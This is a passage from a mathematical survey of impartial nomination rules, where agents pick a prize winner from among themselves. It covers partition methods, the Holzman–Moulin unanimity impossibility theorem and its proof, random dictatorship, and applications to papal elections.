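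Majority with default doesn't have this problem. Moving a vote to i* may lower another agent's total but cannot give another agent a majority. In the case just described, nobody has three votes before or after agent 3 switches, so agent 5 wins both times.

To meet all three conditions, Holzman and Moulin let one agent's vote choose the default. In *majority with default-maker*, a designated agent i₀ nominates the default, j, and the rule ignores j's ballot. An agent other than i₀ and j wins with at least ⌈n/2⌉ nominations from the rest. If no one reaches that threshold, j wins. The default now always has at least one vote, from i₀. Agent j cannot affect who becomes the default or whether anyone else reaches a majority, so the rule is impartial towards j. Every other agent who can win does so on votes that others cast.

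The exception is i₀, who can never win, even if everyone else thinks i₀ deserves the prize. If i₀ could win by a majority, the choice of default could affect whether i₀ wins, because the rule ignores the default's ballot and that ballot might be a vote for i₀. A selfish i₀ would then avoid choosing a supporter as the default.

The rule also needs at least six agents. With five, an agent other than i₀ and j can receive at most two votes that count, and the threshold is three. The nominee of i₀ therefore always wins, and the other four ballots have no effect.

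Majority with default-maker fails two further conditions. *No exclusion* requires that every agent win at some profile. *Positive unanimity* requires that an agent win whenever all the others nominate them. Positive unanimity implies no exclusion, and the converse holds for any rule that is impartial and monotonic. If agent i wins at some profile and the other agents switch their votes to i one at a time, then by monotonicity i keeps winning until all n − 1 of them nominate i. By impartiality, i's own ballot doesn't affect whether i wins, so i wins at every profile where all the others nominate i.

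The table compares the rules for groups of six or more.

| Rule | Impartial | No dummy | No exclusion | Monotonic | Positive unanimity | Negative unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, fixed tie-break | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plurality with default | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority with default | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority with default-maker | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

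### Partition methods

In each of these impartial rules, one agent either wins far too often and has no say, or has a great deal of say and cannot win. In his Düsseldorf slides, Moulin described a way to share these roles between two subgroups. The first subgroup votes among its own members, and anyone who reaches a quota wins. If nobody does, the first subgroup chooses a default agent from the second, and the second holds its own vote with that default. Every agent can influence the result and can win. But the second subgroup has no influence over whether a member of the first wins, while the first can choose which member of the second has the advantage of being the default.

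Holzman and Moulin's *partition methods* treat the subgroups more equally. They divide at least seven agents into two or more districts. District 1 has at least four members, including the default agent i*, and every other district has at least three. For a scientific prize, the districts might be fields of research. Agents may nominate anyone else, inside or outside their own district, and the rule then works in two steps.

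1. In each district, look for a *local winner*, a member nominated by more than half of the district. Only votes from inside the district count at this point. In district 1, discard i*'s ballot and require more than half of the other members' votes. If no district has a local winner, i* gets the prize. If exactly one does, that local winner gets it.
2. If there are two or more local winners, they become the candidates and everybody else becomes a voter. Nobody votes again. The prize goes to the candidate with the most nominations from the voters on the original ballots, wherever those voters live. A fixed order of the districts settles ties.

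The default agent can be a local winner like anyone else, and votes in the second step if it isn't one. The order of the districts is almost arbitrary, but Holzman and Moulin require that if there are two districts and exactly one has a threshold of two votes, that district comes first. For example, if there are two districts of four, the threshold is two in district 1, where i*'s ballot doesn't count, and three in district 2. When both have a local winner, six agents are left to vote, and at least three of them nominated the candidate from district 2. The candidate from district 1 can at best tie, so would never win if ties went to district 2.

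Here is a case with seven agents. District 1 is {1, 2, 3, 4}, with agent 4 as the default, and district 2 is {5, 6, 7}. The ballots are:

- 1 nominates 2
- 2 nominates 1
- 3 nominates 1
- 4 nominates 5
- 5 nominates 6
- 6 nominates 5
- 7 nominates 5

In district 1, the ballots of agents 1, 2 and 3 count, so a local winner needs two votes. Agent 1 has the votes of agents 2 and 3. In district 2 the threshold is also two, and agent 5 has the votes of agents 6 and 7. Agents 1 and 5 are therefore the candidates, and agents 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 are the voters. Agents 2 and 3 nominated agent 1, while agents 4, 6 and 7 nominated agent 5, so agent 5 wins by three votes to two.

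Agent 4 cast the deciding vote, because agent 1 would have won by three to two if agent 4 had nominated it. The rule doesn't count the default agent's ballot when determining local winners, but that ballot can still decide who wins the prize.

### Why the partition methods are impartial

Any agent i other than the default must be a local winner to win, and that depends only on how the other members of i's district vote. If i is a local winner, i's ballot cannot change the list of candidates. Nobody else in the district can have a majority, because more than half of the district's votes that count have gone to i, and votes from i's district don't count towards local winners elsewhere. In the second step i's ballot doesn't count, because i is a candidate. So i's ballot cannot affect whether i wins.

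The same argument applies to the default agent when it is a local winner. Otherwise, it wins only if no district has a local winner, and the first step has already discarded its ballot.

The argument depends on each part of the definition. If a plurality were enough to become a local winner, agents could manipulate the result within their district, as they can in an ordinary plurality vote. Holzman and Moulin suggest that a district could require a margin instead of a majority. A local winner would need at least two more votes than any other member, not counting the winner's own ballot. A margin of one would not be enough, because two agents who tied while nominating each other would both qualify. If candidates could vote in the second step, a local winner who admired a rival from another district would have a reason to hide it.

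Under an impartial rule, the agent with the most nominations can lose. In an example with the same districts, agents 1 to 4 all nominate 5, agent 5 nominates 6, agent 6 nominates 7 and agent 7 nominates 6. Agent 5 has four of the seven votes, but none from its own district. Agent 6 has only two, from 5 and 7, but those make it the only local winner, so it gets the prize. Agent 5 could have stopped agent 6 by nominating somebody else. If it had nominated agent 1, for example, the default agent would have won. But agent 5 could not have made itself the winner with any ballot.

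### Who can influence whom

Holzman and Moulin wanted a stronger guarantee than that nobody is a dummy. In their terms, agent i *influences* agent j if, at some profile, i can change whether j wins by changing its own vote. A rule has *full influence* if every agent influences every other agent. Majority with default lacks full influence because the default agent influences nobody, and majority with default-maker lacks it because i₀ never wins, so nobody influences i₀.

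Holzman and Moulin's Theorem 1 states that the partition methods are monotonic and impartial and have full influence. The seven-agent case shows two kinds of influence. Agent 7 can affect who the candidates are. If it nominates agent 1 instead of agent 5, agent 5 has only one vote from its own district and drops out, so agent 1 wins as the only local winner. Agent 4 cannot affect who the candidates are, but it can choose between them. To prove full influence in general, Holzman and Moulin need to show only that for any two agents i and j in one district and any j′ in another, i can switch the prize between j and j′ at some profile. This covers i's influence on members of its own district and on everyone else.

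Monotonicity is less obvious, because moving a vote to the winner can also change the list of candidates. Suppose i is winning the second step, and another agent switches its nomination from a local winner in its own district to i. That local winner may lose its majority and become a voter, and its vote may go to one of i's opponents. The opponent gains one vote, but i has also gained one, so i still wins.

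A physicist in such a scheme can help decide whether the prize goes to physics or to biology, but cannot move it from one biologist to another, because only biologists' votes determine the local winner in biology. Even within a district, an agent sometimes cannot move the prize between two colleagues. In a district of four without the default agent, a local winner needs three votes. One voter could decide between two colleagues only if each already had two votes from the other three members, who cast only three votes in total.

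The partition methods resemble plurality more closely in how they treat groups of voters. Holzman and Moulin observe that a coalition with a strict majority in every district can give the prize to anyone. Roughly, any coalition of more than half the agents has a majority in at least one district and can make a member of that district win.

### Why there has to be a default

In the seven-agent group, suppose 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3 and 3 nominates 1, and 5, 6 and 7 form a similar circle. Neither district has a local winner, so the prize goes to agent 4, whom nobody nominated. The partition methods therefore fail the condition that an agent with no nominations never wins, which is the only condition in the table they fail.

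The rule needs a default agent because somebody must win at every profile. If the group could withhold the prize, it could require a majority of all the votes without giving anyone special treatment. When the group must award the prize, changing the details of the construction cannot help because, by the theorem in the next section, every impartial, monotonic rule that excludes nobody must sometimes choose an agent with no nominations.

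Holzman and Moulin argue that the default case may be very rare. If the districts are natural ones, people will tend to nominate colleagues from their own district, and with many districts it is unlikely that all of them will be deadlocked. The argument depends heavily on people voting locally. If each of the seven agents nominates a random member of their own district, there is no local winner in about 10% of cases. If they choose at random from the whole group instead, the figure is about 77%.

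More districts help only when agents vote at random within their own district. A district of three then has a local winner three times out of four, so each additional district of three cuts the chance of a general deadlock to a quarter of what it was. If votes are spread evenly over the whole group of n agents, a district of three has a local winner with probability 3/(n − 1)². The roughly n/3 districts together produce only about 1/n local winners on average, so the default agent wins almost every time in a large group.

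Ranked ballots solve this problem. In a variant that Holzman and Moulin describe, each agent ranks all the others. The first step counts each agent's favourite within its own district, and the second counts each voter's favourite among the candidates. Every ballot then contains a local vote. Moulin states that if all rankings are equally likely and the districts stay below some fixed size, the probability of at least one local winner tends to 1 as the group grows, so the default agent's advantage disappears in the limit.

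The partition methods and both rules with a fixed default work in the same way if some agents abstain. Majority with default-maker doesn't, because it has no default if i₀ abstains.

### Cross-partition methods

*Full pivots* is a stronger condition than full influence. It requires that for any three agents i, j and j′, there is a profile at which i's vote decides whether j or j′ wins. The partition methods fail this condition, as the example of the physicist and the biologists shows. Holzman and Moulin's *cross-partition methods* meet it by letting an agent qualify through support from other districts. These methods need at least thirteen agents, divided into a default agent and three or more districts of nearly equal size.

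The paper's illustration has fourteen agents, with agent 14 as the default.

| | District 1: men | District 1: women | District 2: men | District 2: women | District 3: men | District 3: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Old | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 |

A member of district 1 becomes an "outer hero" with the votes of an entire age group in district 2 and an entire gender group in district 3. Members of district 2 need an age group in district 3 and a gender group in district 1, and members of district 3 need an age group in district 1 and a gender group in district 2. An "inner hero" has the votes of everyone else in their own district. The candidates are the outer heroes or, if there are none, the inner heroes. If there are no candidates, the default agent wins, and if there are several, the other agents' original votes decide between them. Suppose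 6, 7, 11 and 13 nominate agent 1, which makes agent 1 an outer hero. Each age group in district 3 and each gender group in district 2 then has a member who voted for agent 1, so no one outside district 1 can be an outer hero. Agent 5 can still become one with the votes of 8, 9, 10 and 12. If agent 1 is ahead of agent 5 in the final count, agent 6, who belongs to another district, can disqualify agent 1 and make agent 5 win by switching to agent 5. By Theorem 2, these methods are impartial and monotonic and have full pivots. Holzman and Moulin themselves consider them too complex for practical use.

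### Groups of two, three and four

Partition methods need at least seven agents, and very small groups have far fewer options. To find out what is possible at all, Holzman and Moulin drop the requirement that agents vote by nominating someone. Each agent can send any kind of message, such as a 0 or a 1, and the rule picks a winner based on these messages.

With two agents, the rule must be constant. Agent 1's message cannot affect whether agent 1 wins, so it cannot affect whether agent 2 wins either, and the same holds for agent 2's message. With three agents, an impartial rule is either constant or lets one agent choose between the other two.

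To prove this for three agents, suppose the rule isn't constant. Then at some profile, some agent, say agent 1, can change the winner while the messages of agents 2 and 3 stay fixed. Agent 1 can't win with any of its messages there. Its own message can't affect whether it wins, so it would win with all of them and couldn't change the winner. Each of its messages therefore gives the prize to agent 2 or agent 3, with some message a giving it to 2 and some message b giving it to 3.

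Now suppose agent 3 changes its message while agent 1 still sends a. Agent 3 was losing, so by impartiality it still loses. Agent 1 cannot win either. If it did, it would also win after switching to b, but agent 3 was winning under b and cannot change that by changing its own message. So agent 2 still wins, and it keeps winning whatever message it sends itself. Agent 2 therefore wins whenever agent 1 sends a, and by the same reasoning agent 3 wins whenever agent 1 sends b.

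Four agents are enough for a rule that excludes nobody and has no dummy. The rule grew out of a question in economics about dividing a bundle of goods among people who all want as much as possible. A method is efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In 1991 Lin Zhou proved that with two people, any strategyproof and efficient method always gives everything to the same person. For three or more people, Zhou conjectured that under any such method at least one person always gets nothing. Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein had already found a three-person method in which one person's report decides which of the other two gets everything.

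An impartial rule for awarding a prize gives such a method if the prize is the whole bundle. Everybody wants the bundle, so strategyproofness amounts to impartiality, and nobody else can gain without the winner losing. Kato and Ohseto (2002), in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies*, used this to refute the conjecture for four or more people. They place everyone except agent n in a ring and sort all reports into two types, A and B. An agent in the ring wins if its right-hand neighbour reports B and all the other ring members report A, regardless of its own report. If no one in the ring qualifies, agent n wins. Everybody can win under this rule, but agent n's report never affects the outcome. Kato and Ohseto (2004), in *Non‐Dummy Agents in Pure Exchange Economies*, presented methods in which every agent's report can matter.

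In *Note on social choice allocation in exchange economies with many agents*, Momi (2013) proved that Zhou was right about three people. A strategyproof and efficient method for three must either always favour the same person or depend entirely on the report of someone who always gets nothing. These are the same two possibilities as for a prize, although here the method could have divided the goods.

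Holzman and Moulin adapt the 2004 construction to prizes. With four agents, each sends a 0 or a 1, and the winner is as follows:

| Messages of 1, 2, 3 | Winner if 4 sends 0 | Winner if 4 sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

If the first three agents all send the same message, agent 4 wins. Otherwise, one of the three differs from the other two, and agent 4's message decides which of those two wins. Agent 1 wins when agent 4 sends 0, agent 2 sends 1 and agent 3 sends 0, or when all three messages are reversed. Agent 1's own message doesn't affect whether it wins, and similar conditions hold for agents 2 and 3. Each agent wins at four of the sixteen profiles. Moulin found that with four agents and two messages each, this is the only impartial rule that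 excludes nobody and has no dummy, apart from versions that rename the agents or the messages.

The rule is fair in this respect, but agents who submit a 0 or a 1 express no view about who deserves the prize. In the abstract of his talk, Moulin reports that a rule based on nominations can satisfy impartiality, positive unanimity, monotonicity and no dummy together if and only if there are at least five agents.

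The following rule for five agents meets all four conditions. If agents 3 and 4 each nominate 1 or 2, the prize goes to whichever of 1 and 2 has more votes from 3, 4 and 5, and to agent 1 if they tie. If at least one of 3 and 4 nominates someone else, agent 3 wins if 1, 2 and 4 all nominate 3, and agent 4 wins if 1, 2 and 3 all nominate 4. In every other case agent 5 wins. Agent 5's ballot can decide between 1 and 2, but it never affects whether agent 5 wins. If 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3, 3 nominates 4 and 4 nominates 1, agent 5 wins with no votes.

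## The unanimity theorem

Every impartial deterministic rule described so far that lets agents nominate whomever they like has at least one of two faults. Some, including majority with default and the partition methods, can give the prize to an agent whom nobody nominated. Others, including majority with default-maker, can deny it to an agent whom all the others nominated. Holzman and Moulin proved (Theorem 4) that in the single-nomination setting, no impartial deterministic rule satisfies both positive unanimity, which requires that an agent nominated by all the others wins, and negative unanimity, which requires that an agent nominated by nobody does not win.

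Positive unanimity is a weak condition because it applies to very few profiles. An agent whom all the others nominate is a *unanimous favourite*. Ten agents can produce about 3.5 billion profiles, but only 90 contain a unanimous favourite, since any of the ten agents could be the favourite and that agent could nominate any of the other nine. Even so, an impartial rule that never chooses an agent without votes must fail to choose the favourite in some of those 90 profiles.

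As a corollary, no rule satisfies impartiality, no exclusion, negative unanimity and monotonicity together. The previous section showed that an impartial and monotonic rule under which every agent can win must also satisfy positive unanimity, so by the theorem it must sometimes choose an agent with no votes.

With three agents, impartiality and positive unanimity already conflict. Suppose 1 nominates 2, 2 nominates 3 and 3 nominates 1. By symmetry, we can assume that agent 1 wins. If agent 1 then switches to nominating agent 3, agent 1 must still win by impartiality. But both other agents now nominate agent 3, so agent 3 must win by positive unanimity.

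With four or more agents, majority with default satisfies both of those conditions, so a proof has to use negative unanimity as well. Negative unanimity and impartiality alone would conflict if agents could abstain, but they are compatible when each agent must nominate exactly one agent, so Holzman and Moulin needed a much longer argument. A deterministic rule may choose any agent in a circle of votes, so following the winner from one profile to the next soon produces many cases. Holzman and Moulin avoid this by turning the rule into a lottery that treats all agents alike.

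### Averaging over names

A randomized rule φ gives each agent i a probability φ_i(x) of winning at each profile x. Negative unanimity now means that an agent with no votes has probability 0, and positive unanimity means that a unanimous favourite has probability 1. Holzman and Moulin add a condition called *symmetry*: if the agents exchange names, both as voters and as candidates, their probabilities of winning must be exchanged in the same way. No deterministic rule is symmetric, because when n agents each nominate the next in a circle, symmetry requires each of them to win with probability 1/n.

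Any rule can be made symmetric by averaging. Hand out the numbers 1 to n to the agents at random, rewrite the profile in terms of these numbers, apply the rule, and give the prize to whoever holds the winning number. In symbols,

φ^sym_i(x) = (1/n!) Σ_σ φ_σ(i)(x^σ).

The sum runs over all n! ways σ of assigning the numbers to the agents, where σ(i) is the number that agent i receives and x^σ is the rewritten profile. For example, suppose the original rule gives the prize to whomever agent 1 nominates. After averaging, the agent who receives the number 1 chooses the winner, so each agent is equally likely to be the one who chooses.

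Averaging preserves all three of the theorem's conditions. Agent i's ballot doesn't affect i's chance of winning under any numbering, so it doesn't affect i's average chance. Under every numbering, an agent with no votes wins with probability 0 and a unanimous favourite wins with probability 1, so their averages are the same. If some rule met all three conditions, its average would therefore be a symmetric lottery that always gave the prize to a unanimous favourite.

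Holzman and Moulin's Proposition 1 shows that no such lottery exists. **If a randomized rule satisfies impartiality, negative unanimity and symmetry, then a unanimous favourite wins with probability (n − 1)/n.** Theorem 4 follows directly. Since a lottery can be averaged in the same way as a deterministic rule, the theorem also holds for randomized rules. Cembrano and colleagues later used a variant of the averaging step in their own impossibility proof.

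### The proof for four agents

With four agents, the proof needs only four profiles.

| Profile | 1 nominates | 2 nominates | 3 nominates | 4 nominates | Chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 |

Profile A is a circle, so by symmetry every agent has a chance of 1/4.

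In profile B, agents 1 and 3 nominate each other, and each also gets one vote from agent 2 or 4. Agents 2 and 4 have no votes and cannot win. Swapping the names of agents 1 and 3, and those of agents 2 and 4, leaves the profile unchanged, so agents 1 and 3 each win with probability 1/2.

Profile C differs from each of the others in a single ballot. Agent 3 can turn C into A by switching their vote from agent 1 to agent 4, so by impartiality agent 3 has a 1/4 chance of being selected in both. Agent 1 can turn C into B by switching their vote from agent 2 to agent 3, so agent 1 has a 1/2 chance in both. Agent 4 has no votes in C, which leaves a 1/4 chance for agent 2.

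Agent 2 can turn C into D by switching its nomination from agent 3 to agent 1, so its chance in D is still 1/4. Agents 3 and 4 have no votes in D, so the remaining 3/4 goes to agent 1, whom all the others nominate. Positive unanimity would require agent 1's chance to be 1.

### The proof for any number of agents

For larger groups, Holzman and Moulin use every graph with the same general shape as these four. Each graph contains a cycle of r agents, called *insiders*, where r is anything from 2 to n. The remaining agents, called *outsiders*, each nominate an insider. Outsiders receive no votes, so only insiders can win.

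By symmetry, an insider's chance depends only on how many outsiders nominate each agent in the cycle, with the agents taken in order from the one after that insider. These counts form a list of r numbers, (a_1, a_2, …, a_r), which add up to n − r. Here a_1 is the number of outsiders who nominate the next agent in the cycle, a_2 is the number who nominate the agent after that, and so on up to a_r, the number who nominate the insider itself. In profile C, where 1, 2 and 3 form the cycle and agent 4 nominates 1, the list is (0, 0, 1) for agent 1, (0, 1, 0) for agent 2 and (1, 0, 0) for agent 3.

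ψ(a_1, …, a_r) denotes the chance that an insider with that list is selected. A unanimous favourite forms a cycle of two with the agent they nominate, and all n − 2 outsiders nominate the favourite. The favourite's chance is therefore ψ(0, n − 2), which is the value needed for the proof.

Impartiality connects cycles of different lengths. Suppose insider i nominates b, and outsider c also nominates b. If i switches from b to c, the cycle runs from i to c to b and is one agent longer. Nobody outside the cycle nominates c, and b has one fewer outside vote than before. Since i made the change, i's chance is the same before and after:

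ψ(a_1, a_2, …, a_r) = ψ(0, a_1 − 1, a_2, …, a_r).

The change also works in reverse. If no outsider nominates the next agent in the cycle, i can skip that agent and nominate the one after. Every list that starts with a positive number therefore has a partner one place longer that starts with 0, and every list that starts with 0, except (0, n − 2), has a partner one place shorter. The list (0, n − 2) describes a cycle of two, where i would have to nominate itself to skip the other agent.

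Now fix r and let T_r be the sum of ψ over all lists of length r. There are C(n − 1, r − 1) of these lists, the number of ways to distribute n − r identical votes among r places. (C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n.) In any one graph, the r insiders' chances add up to 1, and going round the cycle shifts the list by one place at a time. The average of ψ over all lists of length r is therefore 1/r, which gives

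T_r = (1/r) C(n − 1, r − 1) = (1/n) C(n, r).

Finally, take the alternating sum T_2 − T_3 + T_4 − …, ending with T_n. Partners have equal chances, and one partner's list has an even length while the other's has an odd length, so they cancel. Only ψ(0, n − 2) is left, with a plus sign because its length is 2. Hence

ψ(0, n − 2) = (1/n) [C(n, 2) − C(n, 3) + C(n, 4) − … ± C(n, n)].

Adding C(n, 0) − C(n, 1), which is 1 − n, to the bracket gives the full alternating sum of binomial coefficients, which is 0. The bracket therefore equals n − 1, and the favourite's chance is (n − 1)/n. With five agents, T_2 to T_5 are 2, 2, 1 and 1/5, so the favourite's chance is 2 − 2 + 1 − 1/5 = 4/5.

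### Who bears the loss

The value (n − 1)/n also constrains rules that are not symmetric. Let p_i be agent i's chance of winning when all the others nominate i. Only i's own ballot can still vary, and by impartiality it does not affect i's chance, so p_i is a single number. Under the averaged rule, a unanimous favourite is equally likely to take the place of each agent, so the favourite's chance is the average of p_1 to p_n. Since that average is (n − 1)/n, p_1 to p_n add up to n − 1.

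Under any impartial rule that satisfies negative unanimity, the amounts by which the agents' chances of winning as unanimous favourites fall short of 1 therefore add up to exactly 1. Under a deterministic rule, each shortfall is either 0 or 1, so all agents but one win whenever they are unanimous favourites, and the remaining agent loses even with everyone else's vote. Under majority with default-maker, that agent is i₀.

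When everyone else nominates the unlucky agent, the only other person who receives a vote is that agent's own nominee. By negative unanimity, that nominee must win with a single vote, so the agent everyone else nominated chooses the winner instead of winning.

### Dropping one condition at a time

Theorem 4 needs all three of its conditions, because for each one the table in the previous section contains a rule that fails it but meets the other two. Plurality fails only impartiality, majority with default fails only negative unanimity, and majority with default-maker fails only positive unanimity. All three rules are monotonic, so they also show that the corollary needs impartiality, negative unanimity and no exclusion.

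For monotonicity, Holzman and Moulin had to construct a new rule, which works for any group of five or more agents. The rule is impartial, every agent can win and influence the result, and the winner always has at least one vote. With five agents, it works as follows.

1. Agent 5 wins if two agents nominate the same higher-numbered agent, who is 3 or 4, and the remaining member of the first four nominates 5.
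2. Otherwise, set aside the ballot of whomever agent 5 nominates. Among agents 2, 3 and 4, look for those who still have a vote from a lower-numbered agent. The one with the lowest number wins.
3. If there is no such agent, agent 5's nominee wins.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 nominate agent 3, agents 3 and 5 nominate agent 1, and agent 4 nominates agent 5. The first step applies, with agent 4 as the remaining member, so agent 5 wins with one vote. If agent 1 now switches to agent 5, the extra vote makes agent 5 lose to agent 3. The first step no longer applies, and the second step sets aside agent 1's ballot because agent 5 nominates agent 1, but agent 2's vote for agent 3 still counts.

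Impartiality is easy to check as long as the same step decides the winner. Agent 5 can win only in the first step, which doesn't use agent 5's ballot. In the second step, the winner's ballot could only have helped someone with a higher number. In the third, the rule has set aside the winner's ballot. An agent might still try to win by changing which step applies, but the two votes in the first step prevent this. In the example, agent 1 can stop agent 5 from winning, but could win only in the third step, with agent 5's nomination. But if agent 5 nominates agent 1, agent 2's vote for agent 3 counts, and the rule never reaches the third step. Agent 2 is in the same position. If agent 4 switches, at least one of the two votes for agent 3 still counts, so agent 3 comes before agent 4. Agent 3's own ballot doesn't affect whether the first step applies.

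Agent 5 wins at only 64 of the 1,024 profiles. It is the only agent that cannot win when all the others vote for it, because it wins only if two of them vote for someone else. No such rule exists for four agents, because impartiality, no exclusion and negative unanimity conflict even without monotonicity.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship, the impartial lottery that gives the prize to the nominee on a randomly drawn ballot, also meets the other two conditions of Proposition 1, because an agent with no votes can't win and the draw treats everyone alike. A unanimous favourite loses only if their own ballot is drawn, which happens with probability 1/n. Every agent therefore bears an equal share of the loss that a deterministic rule places on one person.

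It is also universally strategyproof in Alon and colleagues' sense. The person with the winning ballot alone decides who is selected, but cannot choose themselves.

Random dictatorship fits the value (n − 1)/n. Holzman and Moulin found that it is the only lottery that satisfies impartiality, negative unanimity and symmetry for groups of up to four, but not for groups of five. Their counterexample is the average of the five-agent rule above over all ways of numbering the agents.

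Consider a profile in which two agents nominate each other and the other three form a circle. Every agent has one vote, so random dictatorship gives each a chance of 1/5. Under the five-agent rule, the first step never applies, because nobody has two votes. Whichever way the agents receive their numbers, the winner comes from the cycle that doesn't contain agent 5:

- Going round that cycle, the numbers must rise at least once, so somebody has a vote from a lower-numbered agent. The rule counts this vote, because agent 5's nominee is in the other cycle.
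- In agent 5's own cycle, the rule sets aside the ballot of agent 5's nominee. Any other vote there is either for agent 5 or from agent 5, so it cannot help anybody in the second step.

The number 5 falls in the cycle of three with probability 3/5, and the prize then goes to one of the pair. Each member of the pair wins with probability 3/10, and each member of the larger cycle with probability 2/15. The three conditions therefore allow a lottery that gives agents in a small cycle a better chance than agents in a large one, even though all of them have the same score. This profile has two cycles, so it is not among the graphs used in the proof of Proposition 1.

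Holzman and Moulin's results thus describe only part of the class of impartial rules. By Theorem 3, the only impartial deterministic rules with anonymous ballots are the constant ones. For a symmetric lottery that satisfies negative unanimity, Proposition 1 gives the value when there is a unanimous favourite. Neither result describes all the impartial rules that use signed ballots. The partition methods are examples of such rules, but they may not be the only good ones.

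### Treating voters alike, or candidates

Mackenzie (2015), in *Symmetry and impartial lotteries*, got further by separating equal treatment of agents as voters from equal treatment of agents as candidates. One theorem characterises all impartial lotteries that satisfy the first condition, and another characterises all those that satisfy the second. Every lottery in either class is a random choice from a finite set of simple rules.

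The first theorem leads to the result that, with three or more agents, random dictatorship is the only impartial lottery that has anonymous ballots and satisfies negative unanimity. The five-agent lottery above doesn't contradict this, because its ballots aren't anonymous. Rearranging the same votes into a single circle of five would give everyone a chance of 1/5 without changing the scores.

The uniqueness of random dictatorship follows quickly from the first step in the proof of Theorem 3, which works for probabilities too. Under an impartial lottery with anonymous ballots, agent k's chance of winning is a function g_k of k's own score. Take one vote from agent i and give it to agent j. The chances must still add up to 1, so j gains exactly what i loses. Let i's score fall from 1 to 0. Then j's gain is the same whether j is receiving a first vote, a second or a later one, because i's loss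 is the same each time. The same is true for any other pair of agents, so every vote has the same value c, and

g_k(s) = g_k(0) + cs.

Negative unanimity implies that g_k(0) = 0. The winning probabilities sum to 1 and there are n votes, so c = 1/n, and an agent with score s wins with probability s/n.

Without negative unanimity, g_k(0) may be positive for some agents, so they can win without any votes. The value c can even be negative, so that each vote reduces its recipient's chance of winning. A deterministic rule can give only probabilities of 0 and 1. With at least three agents, an agent's score can be 0, 1 or 2, and the probabilities for these scores are spaced c apart, so they can all be 0 or 1 only if c is 0. The rule is therefore constant, which is Theorem 3 again. Mackenzie lists this result among the corollaries.

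A rule is symmetric between candidates if exchanging names on the ballots, such as replacing every 2 with a 3 and every 3 with a 2, changes the winner's name in the same way. The voters stay where they are, and the condition applies only if the exchange leaves nobody nominating themselves. Mackenzie found that the only impartial deterministic rules with this property are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent's nominee always wins. Dictatorships satisfy the condition even though the dictator can never win, because an exchange that put the dictator's name on the dictator's own ballot would not produce a valid profile.

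Both kinds of symmetry are strong requirements. In *A new axiomatic approach to the impartial nomination problem*, Edelman and Por (2021) derived random dictatorship without them. They let the size of the group vary, so their axioms can relate how a rule behaves in different groups. The axioms express consistency and proportionality, and require a rule to behave well with respect to the structure of the nomination graph. Edelman and Por call it surprising that these axioms lead to the same rule as the symmetry conditions. The agreement strengthens the case for random dictatorship for a group that wants to use a lottery, at least if the group finds either set of axioms compelling.

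### Cardinals and black smoke

All the impossibility results in this section require that somebody win at every profile. In a papal election, by contrast, a round of voting can end without a winner. Olckers and Walsh's survey includes a later paper by Mackenzie that applies the theory of impartial rules to papal elections.

From 1621 to 1945, a cardinal could not vote for himself and needed two-thirds of the votes to win. This rule is impartial because a cardinal's own ballot cannot help him reach a fixed threshold. It also satisfies both unanimity conditions. If nobody reaches two-thirds, the cardinals don't need a default winner.

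Suppose that n electors, where n is at least three, each nominate one other elector, and that a round may end without a winner. Mackenzie proved that a deterministic rule then satisfies impartiality, monotonicity, positive unanimity, anonymous ballots and symmetry between candidates if and only if it is a supermajority rule. Such a rule elects whoever receives at least t votes, for some fixed t greater than n/2 and no greater than n − 1. When n is at least seven, the theorem fails if any one of the five conditions is dropped.

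The theorem depends on the ban on voting for oneself, which is hard to enforce with a secret ballot. The old papal ballots solved this problem by having each cardinal sign his ballot, then fold and seal the part with his signature. The signatures were needed only if the winner had exactly the minimum number of votes. In 1945 Pius XII introduced a simpler ballot without signatures and raised the threshold by one vote, so that a winner would have two-thirds even without his own vote. Later popes removed the extra vote, restored it and removed it again.

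Raising the threshold doesn't restore impartiality, because a cardinal who is one vote short of any threshold can still elect himself. When electors may vote for themselves, every impartial deterministic rule with anonymous ballots either always elects the same person or never elects anyone. Whether a fair vote count can be impartial at all depends on whether electors may name themselves on their ballots.

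Withholding the prize works only as long as the group can wait. If the cardinals remained deadlocked and the next round had to produce a pope, Theorem 4 would apply again. Mackenzie suggests considering random dictatorship for such a last round. The cardinals would seal their ballots, draw one and burn the others, then swear to accept the man named on the drawn ballot before opening it. A unanimous favourite might lose, but a conclave that had one would not have reached a deadlock. The method also has a biblical precedent, since the apostles drew lots to replace Judas.

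Groups that must name exactly one winner don't have this option. Tamura and Ohseto showed that, with four or more agents, a rule can satisfy impartiality and both unanimity conditions if it may sometimes choose more than one winner.

### The rest of the class

Mackenzie's two classes are tractable because each consists of mixtures of simple rules. *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information* (Niemeyer and Preusser, 2024) studies a broader problem, in which agents hold private information about one another and the organiser may keep the prize. In this model, however, some impartial lotteries cannot be produced by choosing at random among impartial deterministic rules, so a designer who considered only deterministic rules and their mixtures could miss the best lottery.

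Niemeyer and Preusser also show that finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They conclude that exactly optimal rules are too complex to use, and propose simpler ones based on rankings. These come close to the optimum when no agent has information crucial for judging a large share of the others. Even if a short list of axioms described every impartial rule, a designer would still have to find the best one.

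## Multiplicative guarantees: what share of the top score can be secured

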